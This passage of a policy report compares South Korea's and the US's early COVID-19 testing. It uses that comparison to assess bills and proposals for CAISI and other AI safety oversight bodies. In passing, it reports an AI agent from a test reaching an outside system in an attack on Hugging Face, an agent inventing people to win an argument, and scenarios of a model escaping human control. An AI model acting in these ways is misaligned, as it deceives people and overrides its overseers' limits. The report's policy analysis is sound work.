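- It created an emergency procedure that lets the drug safety ministry temporarily allow unlicensed tests.
- A revised law gave the KCDC more authority over regional governments and private organisations in an outbreak.
- The KCDC formed a standing group with private laboratory experts and gained a division responsible for testing.
- The budget for infectious diseases rose from $58 million to $135 million in 2016, and about half of it went to research, including work on test kits.

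The reforms were incomplete. *COVID-19 in South Korea*, an early account of the pandemic, noted that the government had not built specialised hospitals for infectious diseases and that the KCDC still belonged to the health ministry. The KCDC did not become a separate agency until September 2020.

South Korea first tried the emergency procedure in 2016, during an outbreak of the Zika virus. Approving tests and bringing in private laboratories took about 60 days. For COVID-19 the same work took ten days, because officials could reuse the earlier paperwork and both tests relied on PCR, a method that copies a virus's genetic material until a machine can detect it. Park and colleagues work for the agency they praise, but press reports from February 2020 support their main dates.

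### The same weeks in two countries

| Date in 2020 | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | First confirmed case | First confirmed case |
| 27 to 31 January | Officials meet test companies, publish the KCDC's method and open 18 public testing institutes | The health secretary declares a public health emergency |
| 4 February | The drug safety ministry authorises a company's test | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the CDC's test |
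| 6 and 7 February | 47 medical institutions start testing | The CDC starts shipping kits to public laboratories |
| 10 to 12 February | A second company's test wins approval | The number of laboratories reporting faults rises from 10 to 26 |
| 18 to 21 February | An outbreak emerges at a church in Daegu, and officials start testing about 9,000 members | Seven public laboratories are using the CDC's test |
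| 26 to 29 February | Two more tests win approval | The FDA lets laboratories skip a faulty part of the kit, then lets qualified ones use their own tests |
| 3 March | Capacity has passed 15,000 tests a day | 46 public laboratories can use the CDC's test |

Officials met test companies at Seoul's main railway station during the Lunar New Year holiday. The Star (2020) reported that they summoned more than 20 companies and promised them swift approval. Lee Hyuk-min, a laboratory specialist who was there, recalled the message as "hurry up and develop the kits" (The Japan Times, 2020). Two days later the KCDC published its own method for companies to use as a reference. It took six hours, down from 24 for the procedure it replaced (KCDC, 2020).

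South Korea kept some important checks. Officials compared each company's product with the KCDC's test, and a hospital could start testing only after its staff had completed training and passed a proficiency test.

At first, only one company's test, made by Kogene Biotech, worked, so private hospitals depended on that one approved product for eight days. But the public institutes were using the KCDC's method and could test up to 2,000 people a day, so a fault in Kogene's kit would not have stopped all testing.

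By 1 March, South Korea had tested nearly 100,000 people. The US health secretary, Alex Azar, put the American total that day at a little over 3,600. By 17 March, South Korea had tested about 290,000 people, while American officials counted about 60,000 tests. South Korea had done about 30 times as much testing per person.

### How the American kits failed

The CDC assigned the test's design to a research laboratory that normally had two or three scientists and an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000. In mid-January the laboratory's head asked for about 20 more people with skills such as manufacturing and quality control. He got about 13, some of them part-time. Neither the CDC nor the laboratory had written procedures for developing a test kit, according to *CDC’s Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), a report by the Department of Health and Human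 Services (HHS) Office of Inspector General. The office audits HHS, which includes both the CDC and the FDA.

The kit tested for three stretches of genetic material, called N1, N2 and N3. N1 and N2 were specific to the new virus. N3 also matched related viruses, so that the test might still work if the new virus mutated.

The CDC had no sample of the virus to check its test against, so it needed artificial viral material made from the published genome. Outside manufacturers could not supply this for at least two weeks, so a second CDC laboratory made it while also making the ingredients of the kit. Staff knew this was risky, because even a trace of viral material in a kit would make it give false positives.

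CDC scientists later concluded that contamination had spoiled the N1 part and that N3 had a design flaw. The laboratory's former head disagreed about N3 and about where the contamination happened, though the location matters little for policy. The CDC Advisory Committee to the Director's *Review of the Shortcomings of CDC's First COVID-19 Test* (2023) found the CDC's explanation of N3 more convincing and noted that available computer models could have predicted the flaw.

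The CDC also had a chance to catch the problem before shipping the test kits. Staff ran one quality check with the wrong procedure. When they used the correct procedure, one kit in three failed, but the CDC sent the kits out anyway. Senior officials responsible for the laboratory work said they did not learn of the failed check for months.

The public laboratories tried the kits before using them on patients, as the rules required, so the faults did not lead to wrong diagnoses. But most of the laboratories could not test anyone. Many could have tested patients by leaving out the N3 component. The FDA allowed this on 26 February, 16 days after it first heard of the problem, once the CDC had supplied data showing that the test worked without N3.

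### One supplier and one approval route

The United States had an emergency procedure for authorising tests long before South Korea did, so the lack of one cannot explain the American delay. The FDA gained this power in 2004. *Development of Medical Countermeasures to Middle East Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus* describes a 2013 declaration, after which the FDA used the power to authorise a CDC test for MERS.

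The procedure was meant to speed up testing, but it added a step for laboratories outside the CDC. Normally, qualified hospital and university laboratories could use tests they had designed themselves without asking the FDA first. Once the government declared an emergency, the FDA expected them to get authorisation.

To get authorisation, a developer had to show that its test worked, preferably on samples from patients, which few could obtain. In a survey for the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), 173 of the 226 developers that had looked for suitable material said it was at least somewhat challenging to get. The report also found that many laboratories did not know they could apply. South Korea had dealt with this kind of problem by calling companies to a meeting and telling them what to do.

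The FDA was slow to notice the gap because it dealt with test developers, not with the laboratories using their tests. It assumed that dozens of public laboratories were testing until press reports suggested otherwise. On 21 February the CDC told the FDA that only seven were, but assured it that these laboratories and the CDC's own were meeting the country's needs. Three days later the association of public laboratories asked the FDA to let some of its members use their own tests.

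On 29 February the FDA allowed qualified laboratories to begin testing once they had checked their tests and notified the agency, provided they applied for authorisation within 15 working days. Seven did so in the first week. The number had reached 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May.

For 25 days, the CDC's test kit was the only one authorised in the United States, which made it a single point of failure for the country's testing. The CDC's advisers wrote that there was "no single point of failure", but they were referring to the agency itself, where planning, management, design and quality control had all gone wrong.

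More suppliers would have improved the chance of having a working test. If each new test has a 25% chance of failing, a country that relies on one test has a 25% chance of having none that works. With three tests that fail independently, that chance falls to under 2%. American developers would not have been fully independent, since they all needed the same scarce samples, but contamination at the CDC's laboratory would not have spoiled a university's test.

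The FDA's later flexibility let some poor tests onto the market. In March the agency allowed companies to sell antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection, without reviewing them. By the end of April 164 were on sale, and in May the agency tightened the rules. South Korea had less need to improvise because it had decided years earlier which checks to shorten in an emergency and which to keep.

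A government could similarly decide in advance who may declare an AI emergency, which approvals testers may then skip and which security checks still apply. It could also vet a second team in case the main one is unavailable. The ten days South Korea needed in 2020, compared with 60 for Zika, suggest that it should also practise its emergency response. Building tools in advance also saves time, as UK AISI's cyber ranges did when Mythos Preview appeared.

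Replacing a supplier is harder in AI than in virus testing. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 10 January 2020, so any laboratory could start designing a test. Outsiders need the developer's permission to work on a closed model, so Britain had no good substitute when it lost access to Mythos 5.1.

### Limits of the comparison

South Korea is smaller, with about 52 million people, and its national agency at first had to coordinate only 18 public institutes. The CDC had to supply more than 100 laboratories, many of them run by individual states. This made the American task harder, but it does not explain why the kits were faulty. Having many laboratories can also be an advantage if they are free to develop their own tests.

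South Korea's experience with MERS in 2015 also mattered. South Koreans followed public health advice more closely in 2020 than they had during MERS, according to a poll cited in *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*. Officials who remembered MERS probably also found it easier to act when the country had only four coronavirus cases. A country without that experience could copy South Korea's procedures and still hesitate to use them.

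Privacy law affected what happened after a positive test. After MERS, South Korea allowed health officials to trace contacts by collecting infected people's phone locations and card payment records. American officials had no comparable national power. Faster testing would therefore have helped the United States less than it helped South Korea, though doctors would still have known much sooner where the virus was spreading.

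South Korea was also lucky with timing. The church outbreak came to light 11 days after private hospitals began testing. At the earlier limit of 2,000 people a day, testing the 9,000 church members alone would have taken four or five days. Park and colleagues warn that the country would need longer to prepare for a completely unfamiliar disease, or for one whose tests it had to import.

American laboratories were running short of other supplies as well as test kits. Manufacturers had released more than five million tests by the second week of March, but laboratories had performed only about 60,000 by March 17. A working CDC kit in early February would therefore have removed one obstacle, but laboratories would soon have run into others.

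South Korea's preparations gave it a working testing system several weeks before the United States had one, but this early lead did not determine how the rest of the pandemic went. The United States began vaccinating people in December 2020, more than two months before South Korea, and in March 2022 South Korea recorded over 600,000 new cases in a single day. South Korea's death rate over the whole pandemic was still only about a fifth of the American one, but masks, contact tracing, vaccines and the population's general health all contributed to that difference, so it cannot be credited to early testing alone.

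### The CDC after 2020

The advisers recommended that the CDC appoint a senior leader for its laboratories and rehearse plans for testing for new diseases. The CDC had already published guidance on running laboratories in an emergency. In 2023 KFF Health News reported that the CDC was using the advisers' findings as a guide, but that a change of leadership complicated the work.

Much greater disruption followed in August 2025, when the Trump administration removed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after the Senate confirmed her. *White House isn't ready to nominate a new CDC director* (Goodman and Cancryn, 2026) reports that she told Congress she had lost her job for refusing to "rubber-stamp" changes to vaccine policy. Her lawyers argued that only the president could dismiss her, and that he had not done so.

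TRT World reported that three senior officials resigned shortly afterwards. Two of them, Demetre Daskalakis and Daniel Jernigan, led the centres whose laboratories made the 2020 test.

Monarez was the first director to need Senate confirmation, under a law Congress had passed a few years earlier. The law did not stop the administration from removing her, but it made her harder to replace. Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, acted as director until February 2026. Jay Bhattacharya then took over while still running the National Institutes of Health, much as CAISI's acting director also runs NIST. In March the 210-day legal limit on acting directors expired, and the department kept him in charge without the acting title.

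The Senate confirmed Erica Schwartz as CDC director on 5 August 2026 by 51 votes to 44, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Senate confirms Erica Schwartz as CDC director* (2026). The CDC had gone 343 days without a permanent director.

The CDC had also lost thousands of employees. The health department laid off nearly 10,000 people in spring 2025 as part of a plan to shrink from 82,000 staff to 62,000, though legal action later restored some of the CDC's jobs. The original test suffered from a shortage of people who knew how to manufacture and check a kit, and a smaller agency would have fewer of them to reassign to that work. The cuts do not prove, however, that the agency would repeat the mistakes of 2020.

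Trust in the CDC has also fallen. In KANW's *Dr. Erica Schwartz confirmed as CDC director, filling a leadership vacuum* (2026), Georges Benjamin of the American Public Health Association said that people now have to "second-guess and verify" what the CDC tells them. The FDA would have benefited from such scepticism in February 2020, when the CDC said seven laboratories were enough. In an emergency, though, a laboratory that doubts the CDC's instructions will take longer to follow them, even when they are right.

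## Proposals for more durable bodies

By December 2026 members of Congress had introduced bills to put CAISI into law and to give other agencies new powers over frontier models. AI companies, think tanks and foreign governments had also made proposals. Most would fix only one weakness, so a body could gain a statute but no better access to models, or hire more staff whose findings nobody has to act on.

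### The bills to put CAISI into law

Republican congressman Jay Obernolte wants CAISI to outlast individual presidents. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* quotes him telling a hearing that it was "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency". His AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would establish the centre inside NIST under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June.

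The version that Obernolte put to the committee, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would make several practical changes:

- The Commerce Secretary would have to appoint a director within three months of the bill becoming law.
- The director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.
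- CAISI could pay up to 15 specialists as much as the vice president's official salary, which is about $290,000.
- It could share information and exchange staff with similar bodies abroad, except those in adversary countries.
- Congress would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032.

The guaranteed place in White House discussions may be the most valuable of these, because officials restricted Anthropic's models in June with little regard for CAISI's tests. But testing would remain voluntary, and CAISI would have no power to regulate. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, so White House officials could still press for silence, as they did in June. The Commerce Secretary would choose the director, who would have no fixed term. The arrangement would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

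One clause would bar federal, state and local governments from using information a developer gives CAISI to regulate that developer's related activities. This would encourage companies to be open, but it could weaken the link between testing and action. If a company's own logs revealed that a model was dangerous, the Commerce Department might be unable to rely on those logs to restrict the model. It is unclear from the wording whether CAISI's test results would count as information from the developer.

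Obernolte himself called the $20 million "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He proposed $100 million a year and no cap on specially paid experts, then withdrew both amendments because he could not yet say how much money or how many experts CAISI needed. An authorisation also only permits spending, so Congress would still decide each year how much CAISI received.

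An earlier draft offered more generous funding but for a shorter period. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed $100 million a year for three years. CAISI's authority would then have ended, according to ArcaMax.

Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced a Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, on 26 February. It would also give CAISI a legal basis. MeriTalk notes that an earlier version cleared a Senate committee in 2024, but it never became law.

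### How long agencies last

Political scientists have studied whether a statute protects an agency. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 American government organisations that existed in 1923 still existed 50 years later. His comparison missed any agency that the government created after 1923 and closed before 1973, so it was weaker evidence than it seemed that agencies almost never close.

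David E. Lewis corrected for this in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002). He followed more than 400 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62% had been terminated by 1997. He used survival analysis, a statistical method common in medicine, to estimate how an agency's risk of termination at a given age changed with circumstances. The method can include agencies that still existed when the data ended.

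Politics mattered most, as agencies were more likely to be terminated when opponents of the politicians who had created them came to power. In a 2003 book, *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design*, Lewis found that agencies better insulated from the president, for example by fixed terms for their leaders or a place outside the main departments, tended to last longer. The effect of being created by statute is harder to isolate because agencies that presidents create without Congress are usually also less insulated.

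H.R. 9363 would establish CAISI in statute but do little to insulate it from political control. Lewis's data also end in 1997, when the law still let Congress limit a president's power to dismiss commissioners. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, fixed terms probably protect an agency less than they did then. An agency can also survive but lose important powers. CAISI survived a change of party in 2025, but a year later it lost its permission to publish reviews of American models.

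A common objection to statutes is that they lock in rules while the science is still young. The EU's main threshold for systemic risk, for example, counts only the computing used in training. H.R. 9363 sets no such number and would instead give CAISI 180 days to publish a definition of the systems covered, which the centre could update. Even so, the committee had to add work on agents and on AI systems that conduct AI research, which Obernolte's text had not named. A law can avoid much of this problem by guaranteeing a body's existence, funding and access while letting it choose its tests.

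### Prospects after the midterms

H.R. 9363 will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new session begins on 3 January 2027. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped to combine it with other AI bills for a floor vote in December. On 24 November House Republicans were still aiming to pass AI legislation before they lost their majority, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (Vedomosti, 2026).

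*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the new Congress. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a united Democratic party would need four Republican votes. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore predicts hearings and document requests before any major law, and says Congress may have to add AI provisions to bills it must pass, such as the annual defence bill.

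A bill limited to CAISI has better prospects than most. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has called putting the centre into law an "important part of the larger AI agenda". Maria Cantwell, a sponsor of the Senate version, is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. The main obstacle is the other measures Congress may attach to the bill. Obernolte wants federal rules to replace many state AI laws, while most Democrats want states to remain free to set stricter rules.

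Other bills would strengthen the response steps that H.R. 9363 leaves alone. None had become law by the start of December.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Trahan | Require incident reports and outside audits; let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | No clear legal power to stop an unsafe model |
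| American AI Security Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) | Make developers give the NSA access for a 30-day review before release, with a possible 30-day extension | Voluntary access |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown | No clear legal power to stop an unsafe model |
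| ROOT CAUSE Act | Morgan Luttrell (Republican) and Ritchie Torres (Democrat) | Set up a board at CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including those that involve AI | No official accident investigator for AI |
| BRIDGE AI Act | Vince Fong (Republican) | Pilot a scheme to bring outside AI specialists into CISA | Too few experts |

The FRONTIER Act would make the biggest changes. Trahan is revising it so that it replaces only weaker state laws, and Lau and colleagues report that she may proceed without her co-sponsor, Obernolte. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the Act's emergency power would cover a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release. Covering internal use matters because the Hugging Face attack began inside OpenAI.

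Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its role in that attack, but the bill might not have covered it. The incidents it defines must occur outside structured testing and involve systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill would be more useful if it covered any agent that reaches an outsider's system, even one that started in a test.

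Gottheimer's bill has a similar gap. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, NSA reviewers would look for serious hacking abilities and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so an agent that invents people to win an argument about code might pass. The bill addresses the complaint that government reviews take too long by allowing a developer to release its model if the NSA misses the deadline. But under that rule, an understaffed reviewer could let a dangerous model through by running out of time.

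Like the NTSB, the ROOT CAUSE board could investigate and recommend but not regulate. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on the board's findings, which should make witnesses more candid. But unlike the NTSB, the board would sit inside CISA, whose own response it might have to examine.

### More money and more people

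OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went to Washington in June to ask for more money for AI testing at the Commerce Department. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026), the company wanted the department to hire more scientists who understand cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. Altman also argued against requiring developers to get approval before releasing models. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Reuters noted that federal requirements could reduce the industry's profits if they slowed the release of new models.

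OpenAI's position had shifted somewhat by September, when it asked Congress for mandatory rules that included "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). A gate could require a developer only to complete certain tests, or to get a good result before proceeding. Requiring a good result would be close to the approval that Altman had opposed. The company also backed the FRONTIER Act's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

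Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the European Commission to expand its enforcement team from 36 people to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). That would be a net gain of about 30 people a year, and the 38 extra posts the Commission has proposed would cover less than a third of the total increase. The expansion would make the AI Office less dependent on complaints and on the documents companies send it, but it would not change the EU's rigid pay scales.

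Critics of larger bodies fear that extra staff will produce extra reviews and slow innovation. That can happen, especially where an agency earns more by taking longer, as the NRC does by charging hourly fees. But where a review is compulsory, having too few staff also causes delay. A deadline like the one in Gottheimer's bill, with enough staff to meet it, would protect developers from delay better than keeping the agency small.

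Capture is a harder problem, because staff who hope to work for a developer may be lenient with it. FedScoop reported that Kratsios told Congress CAISI should recruit people for "tours of duty", and short stays mean more staff will soon be looking for their next job. Rules on shareholdings and a waiting period before joining a tested company would help, but would also deter some candidates. Small bodies are also at risk, as the small FAA office that oversaw Boeing relied heavily on information from the company.

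A government can also arrange for help from people it does not employ year-round. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, argues that officials should plan for AI emergencies as they do for terrorism and pandemics, where nobody knows exactly what will happen or when. It examines whether the US government could detect, prevent and respond to threats in three scenarios: a model escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a model, and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

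Emergency planning commonly includes reserve staff. The Federal Emergency Management Agency trains reservists in advance and pays them when it deploys them, and a 2022 law protects their ordinary jobs while they are away. An AI reserve would be harder to build, because many of the best candidates work for the developers they would have to test. University researchers have fewer conflicts of interest, but they would arrive too late to be of much use unless the government completed their security clearances before an emergency.

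The new AI caucus in the House also plans to serve as a "rapid-response body" after AI incidents, drawing on members' contacts in industry and intelligence. This could help Congress understand an incident quickly. But the caucus has no testers and no right to see a model, so it would depend on what those contacts chose to share.

Multi-year funding would make hiring easier. In 2004 Congress set aside about $5.6 billion to spend over ten years on drugs and vaccines against biological and similar attacks, partly to convince manufacturers that they would still have a buyer when their products were ready. A specialist considering a job at CAISI might want similar assurance that its funding will last, which a yearly appropriation of $10 million cannot give. But Congress would lose its easiest way to correct a badly run body.

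### Evaluators inside the laboratories

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which he committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators would work much like the NRC's resident inspectors, but without a legal right of access.

Some people argue that voluntary arrangements are preferable because they give testers deeper access than a legal demand would. Some evidence supports this. Developers have given UK AISI and CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards removed, while the AI Office is so far known to have received only documents. A company's lawyers have good reason to check every answer it gives to a regulator that can impose fines.

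But when access is voluntary, the company decides how much to give at any given time, as METR found at OpenAI. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. A law could guarantee a minimum, such as access to incident records, and leave companies free to offer more. Governments could also promise not to fine a company over routine observations unless it had hidden something, which would be narrower than the confidentiality clause in H.R. 9363.

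Private evaluators may be quicker to start because they can pay more and hire without following civil service rules. But government testers can be fast too, as UK AISI was with Mythos Preview, so this advantage is smaller than it seems. Gottheimer also argues that private evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. A government could get some of the benefits of both private and government evaluation by choosing the private evaluators itself and paying them through a fund whose money developers cannot withhold. The evaluators would then have less reason to fear losing their contract after a critical report.

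### An industry regulator and an international monitor

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, non-profit organisation that supervises American brokerage firms. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public must join FINRA and pay its fees. FINRA examines its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA and approves its rules.

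A body like this could pay closer to market salaries than a government can, and its budget would not depend on a yearly vote. Membership would also be compulsory, unlike participation in September's White House accord, but Congress would have to pass a law to require it, as it did for brokers.

Developers could end up controlling their own regulator. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, and Madoff had served on the predecessor's board. FINRA has thousands of members, so no single firm pays most of its costs, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and each would have much more influence over its regulator. Government oversight can reduce this risk if the overseer has enough experts to tell when the private body is wrong, so the proposal would make a capable CAISI more necessary.

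Finland and Norway have promoted an international body to monitor AI, which could reduce the dependence on Washington that Britain discovered in September. Governments could agree fairly easily to a body that collects incident reports and warns its members, but a body that inspects laboratories would need the consent of the countries where developers work, above all the United States and China. International nuclear inspectors rely on the same kind of consent. Even a body without inspectors could have helped in the Medicare case if OpenAI had been required to report to it.

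### An illustration: what two budgets buy

The example below uses invented staffing and computing costs to compare a budget of $10 million a year, like CAISI's, with one of £80 million. Suppose each specialist earns $200,000 (£150,000 at $1.33 to the pound). Pensions, taxes and benefits add 30%, which brings the cost to $260,000 (£195,000). Each specialist also needs $240,000 (£180,000) of computing a year, so the total is $500,000 (£375,000) per person.

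If pay and benefits double, they cost $520,000 (£390,000). Computing costs stay the same, so each specialist now costs $760,000 (£570,000).

| Annual budget | Specialists at the original pay | Specialists if pay doubles |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20 | 13 |
| $20 million, as in H.R. 9363 | 40 | 26 |
| £80 million | 213 | 140 |

Doubling pay reduces the number of specialists by about a third rather than a half, because about half of the original cost per person is computing. The results overstate how many specialists each body could employ because they leave out managers, offices, research grants and the cost of building cyber ranges. These omissions help explain why UK AISI has roughly 100 people on about £66 million.

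The loss matters more to the small body. Suppose a safety body wants one specialist on call at all hours in each of five fields, which takes 20 people if four share the shifts in each field. At the original pay, the $10 million body can just cover all five fields, with nobody left for planned work. After the increase, it can cover only three. The £80 million body can still cover all five, with 120 specialists left for other work. To keep its 20 people at double pay, the small body would need $15.2 million a year, which is less than H.R. 9363 would authorise.
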